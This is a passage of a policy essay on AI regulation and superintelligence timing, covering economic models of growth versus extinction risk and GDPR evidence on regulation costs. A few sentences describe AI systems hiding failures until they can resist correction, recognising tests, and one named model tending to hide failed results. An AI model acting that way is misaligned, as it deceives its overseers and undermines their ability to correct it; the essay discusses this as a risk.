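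Buterin's first choice of regulation is legal liability for users, for the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Under one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorisation each week.

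| Position | What it would permit | What it would fund | What it would forbid or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | Development and release without prior approval | Mainly private projects | Conduct that has caused harm |
| Proactionary principle | Innovation, unless a restriction is worth its full cost | No set programme | Activities whose expected harm justifies a proportionate limit |
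| Accelerationism | Nearly all development | Whatever markets support | No category of AI |
| Differential technology development | Technologies that reduce risk, ahead of those that increase it | Safety, defensive and substitute technologies | Risk-increasing technologies, by delay or a halt |
| Defensive acceleration | AI tools under close human direction | Defences that do not concentrate power | Harm, through liability; industrial compute in an emergency |

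The pro-innovation approach covers the top three rows fairly well. The other two rows combine acceleration with precaution, because their supporters would slow a dangerous technology before it caused a catastrophe.

### The argument for investing now

The general argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The benefits of AI are very large.
2. Delay costs lives and income.
3. Rules written early are badly aimed, because nobody yet understands the technology's effects.
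4. People learn to make a technology safe by building and testing it.
5. Therefore governments should encourage investment now and correct mistakes as they appear.

The conclusion also assumes that people will still be able to correct the mistakes. This is obvious for most technologies, but it is the main point in dispute about superintelligence.

### How large the benefits are

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity over the next decade. The committee converts this into as much as £38 billion of additional output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

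Those sums correspond to the top of the range. At the bottom, the yearly addition would be about £12 billion. Over ten years, an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would make the economy about 4% larger than it would otherwise have been, while an extra 1.3 points would make it about 14% larger. Even the smaller gain would be valuable to a country with slow productivity growth. The gains depend on firms and public bodies using AI, and the committee warns that this will not happen if people do not trust it.

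The scientific evidence has become much stronger. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin describes the change since 2024 as a move from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. This shows that AI can solve problems that defeated generations of experts. It is less direct evidence about medicine, where a promising idea must still go through laboratory work and patient trials.

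None of these gains required superintelligence. The OECD's estimate concerns the use of AI across the ordinary economy, and the systems that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis do not outperform humans at everything. These benefits are therefore a strong argument for using AI and funding research on it, but the case for building superintelligence depends on what it would add to them.

The benefits of superintelligence might be very large. Buterin suggested in 2023 that if biotechnology advanced as much over the next 75 years as computing had over the last 75, an end to ageing and disease might no longer seem utopian. Sandberg describes how a safe superintelligence could also help prevent disasters from engineered diseases or other technologies. Humanity runs some risk of such disasters every year it waits, which is a reason for what he calls a "cautious but speedy" approach. He adds that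 researchers still dispute this argument, and that superintelligence might also bring risks it could not handle.

Andreessen also argues for investment by citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. Private investors may therefore spend too little, which gives governments a reason to add public money. But a company that caused a catastrophe would likewise bear only a tiny part of the damage, so its owners may accept more risk than society would.

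### What delay costs

Buterin supports the premise about delay with a century of life expectancy figures. The world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure are far larger. He concludes that delaying technology in general by even ten years is extremely harmful. Reason similarly argues that if governments make it expensive to try new things, people continue to suffer from existing dangers that a new technology could have reduced.

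Andreessen goes further, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in response whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. A fair count of deaths must include both patients who die waiting for a cure and people an uncontrolled system might kill.

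The economic cost of a delay also depends on which AI a government delays. The committee's figures imply that if a country adopted AI across its economy a year late, annual output would be roughly £12 billion to £38 billion lower than it could have been while the gains were building up. Delaying only superintelligence by a year would avoid most of that loss, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. Pausing all frontier training would cost more, since it would also postpone better versions of ordinary tools.

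Many people seem willing to accept some delay. In 2023 Buterin asked in informal polls whether people would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay for a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, whoever the monopolist was, though his followers are not a representative sample. The result surprised Buterin, who worried that people were underestimating what they would lose by waiting.

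### The Collingridge dilemma

The premise about early rules comes from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

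A proposed AI law shows how quickly a rule can end up targeting the wrong models. The California bill that Thierer opposed would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's governor vetoed it in 2024. In *d/acc*, Buterin says this threshold soon looked unreliable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its v3 model, which was close to the best available, for about $6 million. In newer models, costs were also shifting from training to running the finished model. A regulator who relied on training cost could have missed a dangerous model while burdening a harmless one.

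But only half of the dilemma supports waiting to regulate. The other half is that governments may have lost their chance by the time the evidence is clear, because companies will have built data centres, businesses will have reorganised around AI, and a large industry will have a strong interest in preventing change.

Collingridge himself advised keeping options open. He preferred technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply, and he distrusted large projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also worried about competition, because rivals tend to improve the same technology without exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling report that he thought society should avoid decisions it cannot make incrementally.

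Applied to AI, Collingridge's advice supports investment in many smaller systems, along with rules that regulators can revise. It counts against any step that people could not reverse, such as building a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. It therefore gives little support to building superintelligence as quickly as possible.

*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND, which recommends that the United States spend money now to preserve its freedom of action, because nobody knows which path to superintelligence would be best. RAND would invest in AI safety, in ways to monitor compute and verify possible agreements, and in emergency plans. It would also help people find and spread beneficial uses of AI. This spending would make it easier to carry out a later decision to stop.

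### Learning from errors

Thierer's best examples of learning by trial and error come from transport. In *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, published in Reason, he says a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars because the early ones were very risky. Engineers made them safer by learning from failures, and no committee could have worked out all the necessary safety features before the first flight.

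This method works for aircraft because even a terrible crash leaves investigators alive to find the cause, manufacturers able to change the design, and regulators able to ground the remaining planes. Current AI mostly meets the same conditions. Developers could still correct their systems after the break-ins of 2026, which supports Thierer's point about the AI that exists today.

Trial and error is safe only while people can survive every possible failure, and nobody knows at what level of AI ability that stops being true. After a permanent loss of control, no one would be able to apply the lesson. Developers might also notice an error too late, because a misaligned system could hide it until the system was capable enough to resist correction. Past success is limited evidence of future safety, since a developer could correct ten generations of models and lose control of the eleventh.

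Correcting problems as they arise also requires safety work to keep up with development. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks. If that continues, each round of testing will leave more problems unsolved when the next model arrives.

Safety measures can work badly when they are added late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. According to Sandberg, use of the locks lagged for many years because the military resented them, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to zeros. He concludes that engineers should build security in from the start, because organisations settle into habits that make later additions ineffective.

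Differential technology development is meant to prevent this kind of lag, but Sandberg thinks it works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is a clear example, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety but also makes the model more useful, which attracts more investment in capability. A government that funds "AI safety" therefore has to check whether the work reduces danger faster than it increases capability.

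### Whether safety research needs more capable models

Supporters of acceleration reply that researchers cannot make a system safe without studying systems like it. For example, researchers could not study how models recognise that they are being tested until some models could do it. Some of the most important failures may appear only in systems more capable than today's, and theory alone may not predict them.

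The writer Scott Alexander has defended a version of this argument in a plan he calls "plan C". As Buterin summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about safety would first race to build the largest possible lead. They would pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, use the lead to make one system as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up. Alexander does not consider this plan ideal. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause, which he calls plan A.

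Buterin thinks plan C is equivalent to an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people decide that they are the good side and so must get ahead. He tests it with a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. If every company that trusted itself followed plan C, all of them would accelerate. The plan also depends on the leaders recognising the critical moment and being willing to stop then.

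In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a different way to gain time for safety work. A leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and to products based on its existing models. It would resume training if other companies did not pause too. Researchers would still have very capable models to study, and the company would still have products to sell, though rivals could gain ground in the meantime.

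The strength of the reply depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models, which at present is a great deal. For example, they could work on GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to hide failed results without training a successor. If they eventually had nothing more to learn from such models, they would have a better reason to build a slightly more capable one and study that. Under plan C, by contrast, the leading companies would do much of the crucial safety work at the end, on the most dangerous model and with their rivals about to catch up.

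## Weighing growth against catastrophe in economic models

Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the cost of delaying superintelligence against the risk of extinction. Depending on the assumptions, the best policy in their models can be to shut AI down immediately or to accept a risk of extinction above 90%.

### The value of waiting a year

A simple calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives on balance. It counts only people alive now and assumes that a successful superintelligence would save everyone still living when it arrived, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and that 0.8% of the population dies each year.

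If developers launch today, the expected share of today's population that survives is 90%. If they wait a year, 99.2% of people are still alive at the launch. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe by then, the expected share of survivors is 0.992 × (1 − *q*). Waiting is better when

0.992 × (1 − *q*) > 0.90

so *q* has to be below 9.27%. A year's wait therefore pays if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.73 percentage points. For any starting risk *p* and yearly death rate *d*, the cut has to exceed

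(1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's wait (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.73 |
| Risk today is 1% | 0.80 |
| Risk today is 50% | 0.40 |
| Success would save only a quarter of those who die during the year | 0.18 |
| Each year also brings a 0.2% chance of another catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent | 0.91 |
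| One future person counts for every person alive | 0.36 |
| 99 future people count for every person alive | 0.007 |

The risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay varies little in percentage points, but it varies greatly as a share of the starting risk. If the starting risk is 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove four-fifths of it, while at 50% it would have to remove less than a hundredth. If the starting risk is below 0.8%, waiting a year is not worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk.

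Assuming that success saves everyone overstates the case for an early launch. New treatments take time to test and distribute, so many of the people who die during a year's delay would have died anyway. The reduction in catastrophic risk needed to justify waiting also depends on age. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of 4.7 percentage points to prefer waiting, while a healthy 20-year-old would need only about 0.06.

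Counting future people makes waiting more attractive, because a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living, whereas a year's delay would not. But if humanity runs a 0.1% risk of extinction each year from other causes, and superintelligence would end that risk, a year's wait must cut the AI risk by at least 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a similar rule, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble under this rule.

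The same method can find the best length for a delay of several years. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk falls from 10% to 9%, then 8.1%, then 7.3%, and each cut is large enough to justify another year's wait. The fourth cut would be slightly too small, so the best delay is three years. It raises expected survival from 90% to 90.5%, a gain of about 40 million people. If safety work halved the risk each year, the best delay would still be three years, but expected survival would rise to 96.4%. If it removed only a twentieth each year, even a one-year delay would not be worthwhile.

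### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. The AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and brings a yearly extinction risk δ. After *T* years of use, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that any survivors then consume the same amount forever.

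Society chooses *T* to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the utility, or wellbeing, people get from consumption. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future scale the value of every option equally, so they do not affect the choice.

An extra year of AI use raises consumption by *g*. It also brings a chance δ of losing everything. Jones measures the loss with *v*, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption per person, so the expected cost of the extra year is δ × *v*. Society should continue while this cost is less than *g* and stop when

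*v* = *g*/δ

Jones estimates *v* from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is about $250,000 a year. Dividing by average consumption of about $40,000 gives a *v* of roughly 6 today. It rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

How quickly *v* rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. With a higher γ, the wellbeing added by each extra dollar falls faster as people get richer. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and an extinction risk of 1% a year. Under these assumptions, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

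With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, or about 55 times today's consumption. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction.

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and *v* = 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 when *c* has risen 57%, to 11/7. Society stops after about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make people only a sixth better off, and they soon prefer to keep what they have.

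If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5. This is less than *v*, which is already 6, so society should never start using the AI, whatever its risk aversion. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, yet under log utility that difference changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

### How longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He calculates the largest extinction risk society should accept in return for faster growth or infinite consumption, with or without a halving of the death rate.

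| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and a 1% death rate raises the total discount on future life to 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth about a third more. That gain alone justifies a risk of about 25%.

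Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only increases consumption, but raises it if AI also reduces mortality. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption but no change in the death rate, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too. The 91.2% figure assumes that lower mortality also makes the population grow faster permanently. In a different example, with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

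These results compare adopting the AI with never adopting it, so they do not show that a society should take a 25% risk today if it could take a 5% risk in ten years. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the danger. He also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

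### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the danger from AI higher than that.

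If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which safety spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

On these assumptions, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade on reducing the risk. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises this to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs, society should spend at least 1%, and in 33% it should spend nothing, mainly because the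 risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The large percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. He states in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American but would cost each of them about $85,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the equations include the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. The same mismatch would inflate the simulation averages.

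The case for spending is stronger if the danger is larger. With the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same effort would cut the risk by 1.25 points, which is worth $125,000 a person. Jones also suggests in the slides that the United States could easily justify spending a much smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. That is roughly $300 per American, so the spending would pay for itself if it cut each person's risk of death by just 0.003 percentage points. A reduction that small should be easy to achieve if there are enough useful safety projects to fund.

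### Bostrom's optimal timing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have an average of 40 years left. He assumes a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

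If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases people's expected years of life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Here *x* is the risk that everyone dies, 1,400 is the average number of years people would have left if they survived the launch, and 40 is the number they would have left without it. By this measure, the launch is worthwhile at any risk below 97%. The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

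The high limit on acceptable risk no longer justifies launching at high risk if developers can wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates the delay that maximizes people's expected years of life.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
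| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. Very slow progress often favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short delay because the work is soon done. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, a life of many centuries is worth less to them, so they become more cautious. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. The best delay returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

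Bostrom's figures probably overstate the harm of short delays. He estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or a little under 0.8% of the population each year. But an average of 40 remaining years, at a constant death rate, implies that 2.5% die each year. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, his model gives a best delay of eight months. A simple calculation with deaths at 0.8% gives about ten years. The best delay is probably between the two, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

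A more detailed version of the model supports pausing once developers have a system capable enough to launch, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, and then make much slower progress. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

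This strategy depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes without direct evidence. Like Alexander's plan C, it also relies on developers to pause at the right moment and to keep control of the system while they study it. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date is no longer fixed. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, but the results are less useful if the system can recognise a test.

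People would also disagree about the best launch date. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk in return for growth. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off might therefore move faster. But many people would accept some risk to themselves to protect their grandchildren.

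In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The analysis also leaves out the interests of people not yet born. Bostrom's 2003 work showed that if those people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

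### Irreversible damage and slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how a new technology spreads through an economy. They assume that it grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back to the old technology, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the new one has become.

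Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it will strike at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower that 10% chance to about 3.9%. An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it.

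For example, suppose an industry's new technology produces 20% more than the old one. In a disaster it would cause damage worth twice its own output, and there is a 50% chance that the industry could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 3%, and society discounts the future at 5%. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, with the same 10% rate of arrival, the industry should adopt the new technology once the probability of a disaster is below 4.3%.

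If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead, the threshold in the paper's model falls to 2.6%, so the industry should wait for stronger evidence of safety. Faster improvement increases the damage that people could be unable to escape. It also makes the distant future so productive that the output lost to a short delay is small by comparison. In the early years the larger gains can outweigh these effects, but after some point faster improvement always means slower adoption.

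It is usually best to adopt the technology gradually, and to speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms move too fast because they do not pay for all the damage they might cause. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If that were impractical, a government could forbid the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk was low enough.

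The model assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology, and this assumption favours delay. But some harms only become visible in use, and the economist Joshua Gans argues in Project Syndicate for more small-scale experiments and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. Both suggestions fit the model, since an industry that can switch back has less reason to wait.

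The model is more useful for deciding where to use AI than for deciding whether to build superintelligence. It measures damage in lost output and assumes that society survives to continue with the old technology. A hospital can return to its previous software, but losing control of a superintelligence could affect every industry at once, including those that never adopted AI.

### Why faster growth can lower total risk

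The models of delay assume that waiting is fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue, as Sandberg does, that waiting leaves people exposed to existing dangers that new technology might reduce.

Suppose existing technologies pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and humanity needs 100 years of progress at the current speed to remove that risk. The total risk over the century is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the risk lasts 50 years and totals about 4.9%.

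Growth can also make people willing to pay more for safety, because a richer society gets less benefit from extra consumption and has a more valuable future to protect. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve used for inequality and pollution. Aschenbrenner suggested in the 2020 paper that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", when it can build weapons that might destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger for a while but shorten this period.

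These arguments apply to state risk, the danger that continues each year while the world remains at a given level of technology. Transition risk is the danger of taking a new step, such as switching on a superintelligence for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explain that bringing a dangerous experiment forward does not change its total risk. But speed increases the total risk if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk and halves the time, the total risk roughly doubles.

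They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Complete stagnation is therefore a poor safety policy. The result gives weaker support for hurrying superintelligence, because most of the danger from superintelligence is transition risk. A government could also pause superintelligence development while the rest of the economy kept growing.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) accept in an earlier version of their paper that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse the benefit of acceleration. The Kuznets curve requires a government to use its growing wealth to improve safety, and a government that spent the money on other things would still face the added danger. The 2020 paper also describes conditions under which humanity cannot avoid an eventual catastrophe, because danger increases strongly with the size of the economy while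 safety research yields less and less.

A participant in an online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised a further objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Work on unsafe AI may be easier to divide among many people and computers than work on safe AI. If so, general growth would help unsafe projects more than safe ones, and slower growth would be better.

### The inputs that drive the disagreement

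Risk aversion matters most when the main benefit of AI is wealth. In Jones's model with 10% growth and no change in the death rate, raising risk aversion (γ) from about 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%, just below the researchers' median estimate of 5%. Jones thinks the higher values of γ are more plausible. With γ at 1 or below, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing. Risk aversion matters less if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars.

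The result also depends on whether future people count. Under the simple calculation's original assumptions, a year's delay that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would harm people alive today much more than it helped them. The delay would be worthwhile if the calculation also counted ten or more future people for each person alive today. But anyone who gives full weight to all possible future generations may have to accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on such a principle, and does not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

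The third input, how fast a delay reduces the risk, is the one research could do most to settle. Two people who both put the risk at 10% and count only people alive today should disagree about a pause if one expects safety work to remove a tenth of the risk each year and the other expects it to remove a twentieth. The rate depends on how people use the time, such as whether companies move staff to safety research, as Irving proposes. A pause could even raise the risk if chips kept improving and developers then made a sudden leap in capability when it ended.

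*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by allowing the economy to grow without AI and allowing safety to improve during a pause. Both changes weaken the case for taking a large risk immediately. AI adds less if the economy grows anyway, and if a pause makes AI safer, society can have most of the benefit later at a lower risk.

### Whether guesses make the models useless

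These models depend on inputs that nobody knows. Jones describes his own values for the extinction risk as "completely made up", and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result, as raising the risk from 1% to 2% does in Jones's first model. Mistakes in formal models can also go unnoticed. Houlden reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the table of best pauses, and that the corrected code showed some pauses to be worthwhile. Presenting any of these percentages to the public as a scientific finding would be misleading.

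Defenders of these models reply that governments have to choose anyway, and that a decision made without a model still depends on guesses. Someone who says that a pause would cost too many lives is making assumptions about how many people AI would save and how little a pause would improve safety. A model makes those assumptions visible, so others can challenge them.

Models can also show which unknowns matter. In the simple calculation, as the chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to 50%, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls only from 0.79 to 0.40 percentage points. A government could therefore make progress without first settling the chance of extinction. It could ask safety researchers what they would do with an extra year, and whether that work could plausibly lower the risk by three-quarters of a percentage point.

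## Whether safety rules reduce investment and adoption

Economists who weigh growth against the risk of catastrophe usually assume that a society must give up some income to be safer. Critics of AI regulation think the same is true of ordinary safety rules, which they say raise costs, drive companies abroad and protect large firms from small rivals. Supporters answer that safeguards increase growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust.

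Peers made both arguments in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Young of Acton said red tape would favour established companies that can afford compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". Lord Holmes of Richmond, a fellow Conservative, said a country does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. He cited telecoms regulation, which he thought had helped create a successful British industry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee relied on the trust argument in its November report. Economists have tested parts of both claims, mostly outside AI.

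### Venture investment after the GDPR

The best-known evidence on costs comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and erase the personal data that companies hold about them. Companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied 21,726 investment deals in young technology companies between July 2017 and September 2018 in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). They measured how investment changed in the EU after GDPR took effect and subtracted the change in the United States over the same period. The difference is the effect of GDPR if investment in both places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

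Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The damage was most widespread among companies up to three years old. Jia and colleagues estimated that these companies lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs, a range too wide to give more than a rough idea of the harm.

The study covers only about four months after the law took effect, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. The comparison with the United States can also exaggerate the total loss. If an investor moves $1 million from a German company to an American one, the gap between the two countries grows by $2 million, although total investment is unchanged. A European government worried about companies going abroad would still count that as a loss.

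Later work partly answers these doubts. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology*, also compares the EU with the rest of the world and still finds a decline, especially for newer companies and those that depend on data or sell to consumers. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to finance them alone. A lead investor evaluates the company and organises the other backers, so a start-up that loses one may lose this help as well as the investor's money.

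### App entry and exit

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%.

Many of the lost apps would probably have had few users. But developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. They did not put a value on the extra privacy.

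The size of the effect is uncertain because the study has no good comparison group. The GDPR protects EU residents wherever a company is based, so it affected developers worldwide. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in 2018. Apple's store had no comparable collapse, although its developers faced the same law. Google's removals probably account for some of the app losses that Janßen and colleagues attribute to the GDPR.

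Their survey of 650 German app developers is more direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had left the business did not take part, so these figures may be too low.

### Aviation and shared reputations

In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry urged Congress to regulate it because they thought air travel would not reach its commercial potential until the public considered it safe. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Passenger numbers then grew rapidly, but better aircraft and government airmail contracts also helped, and there is no way to observe how much they would have grown without the law. This case is therefore weaker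 evidence of cause and effect than the GDPR studies.

The airline industry wanted safety rules because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline, including careful ones. Each airline therefore bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness. A careful airline may also struggle to match the prices of competitors that spend less on safety. A common standard helps with both problems.

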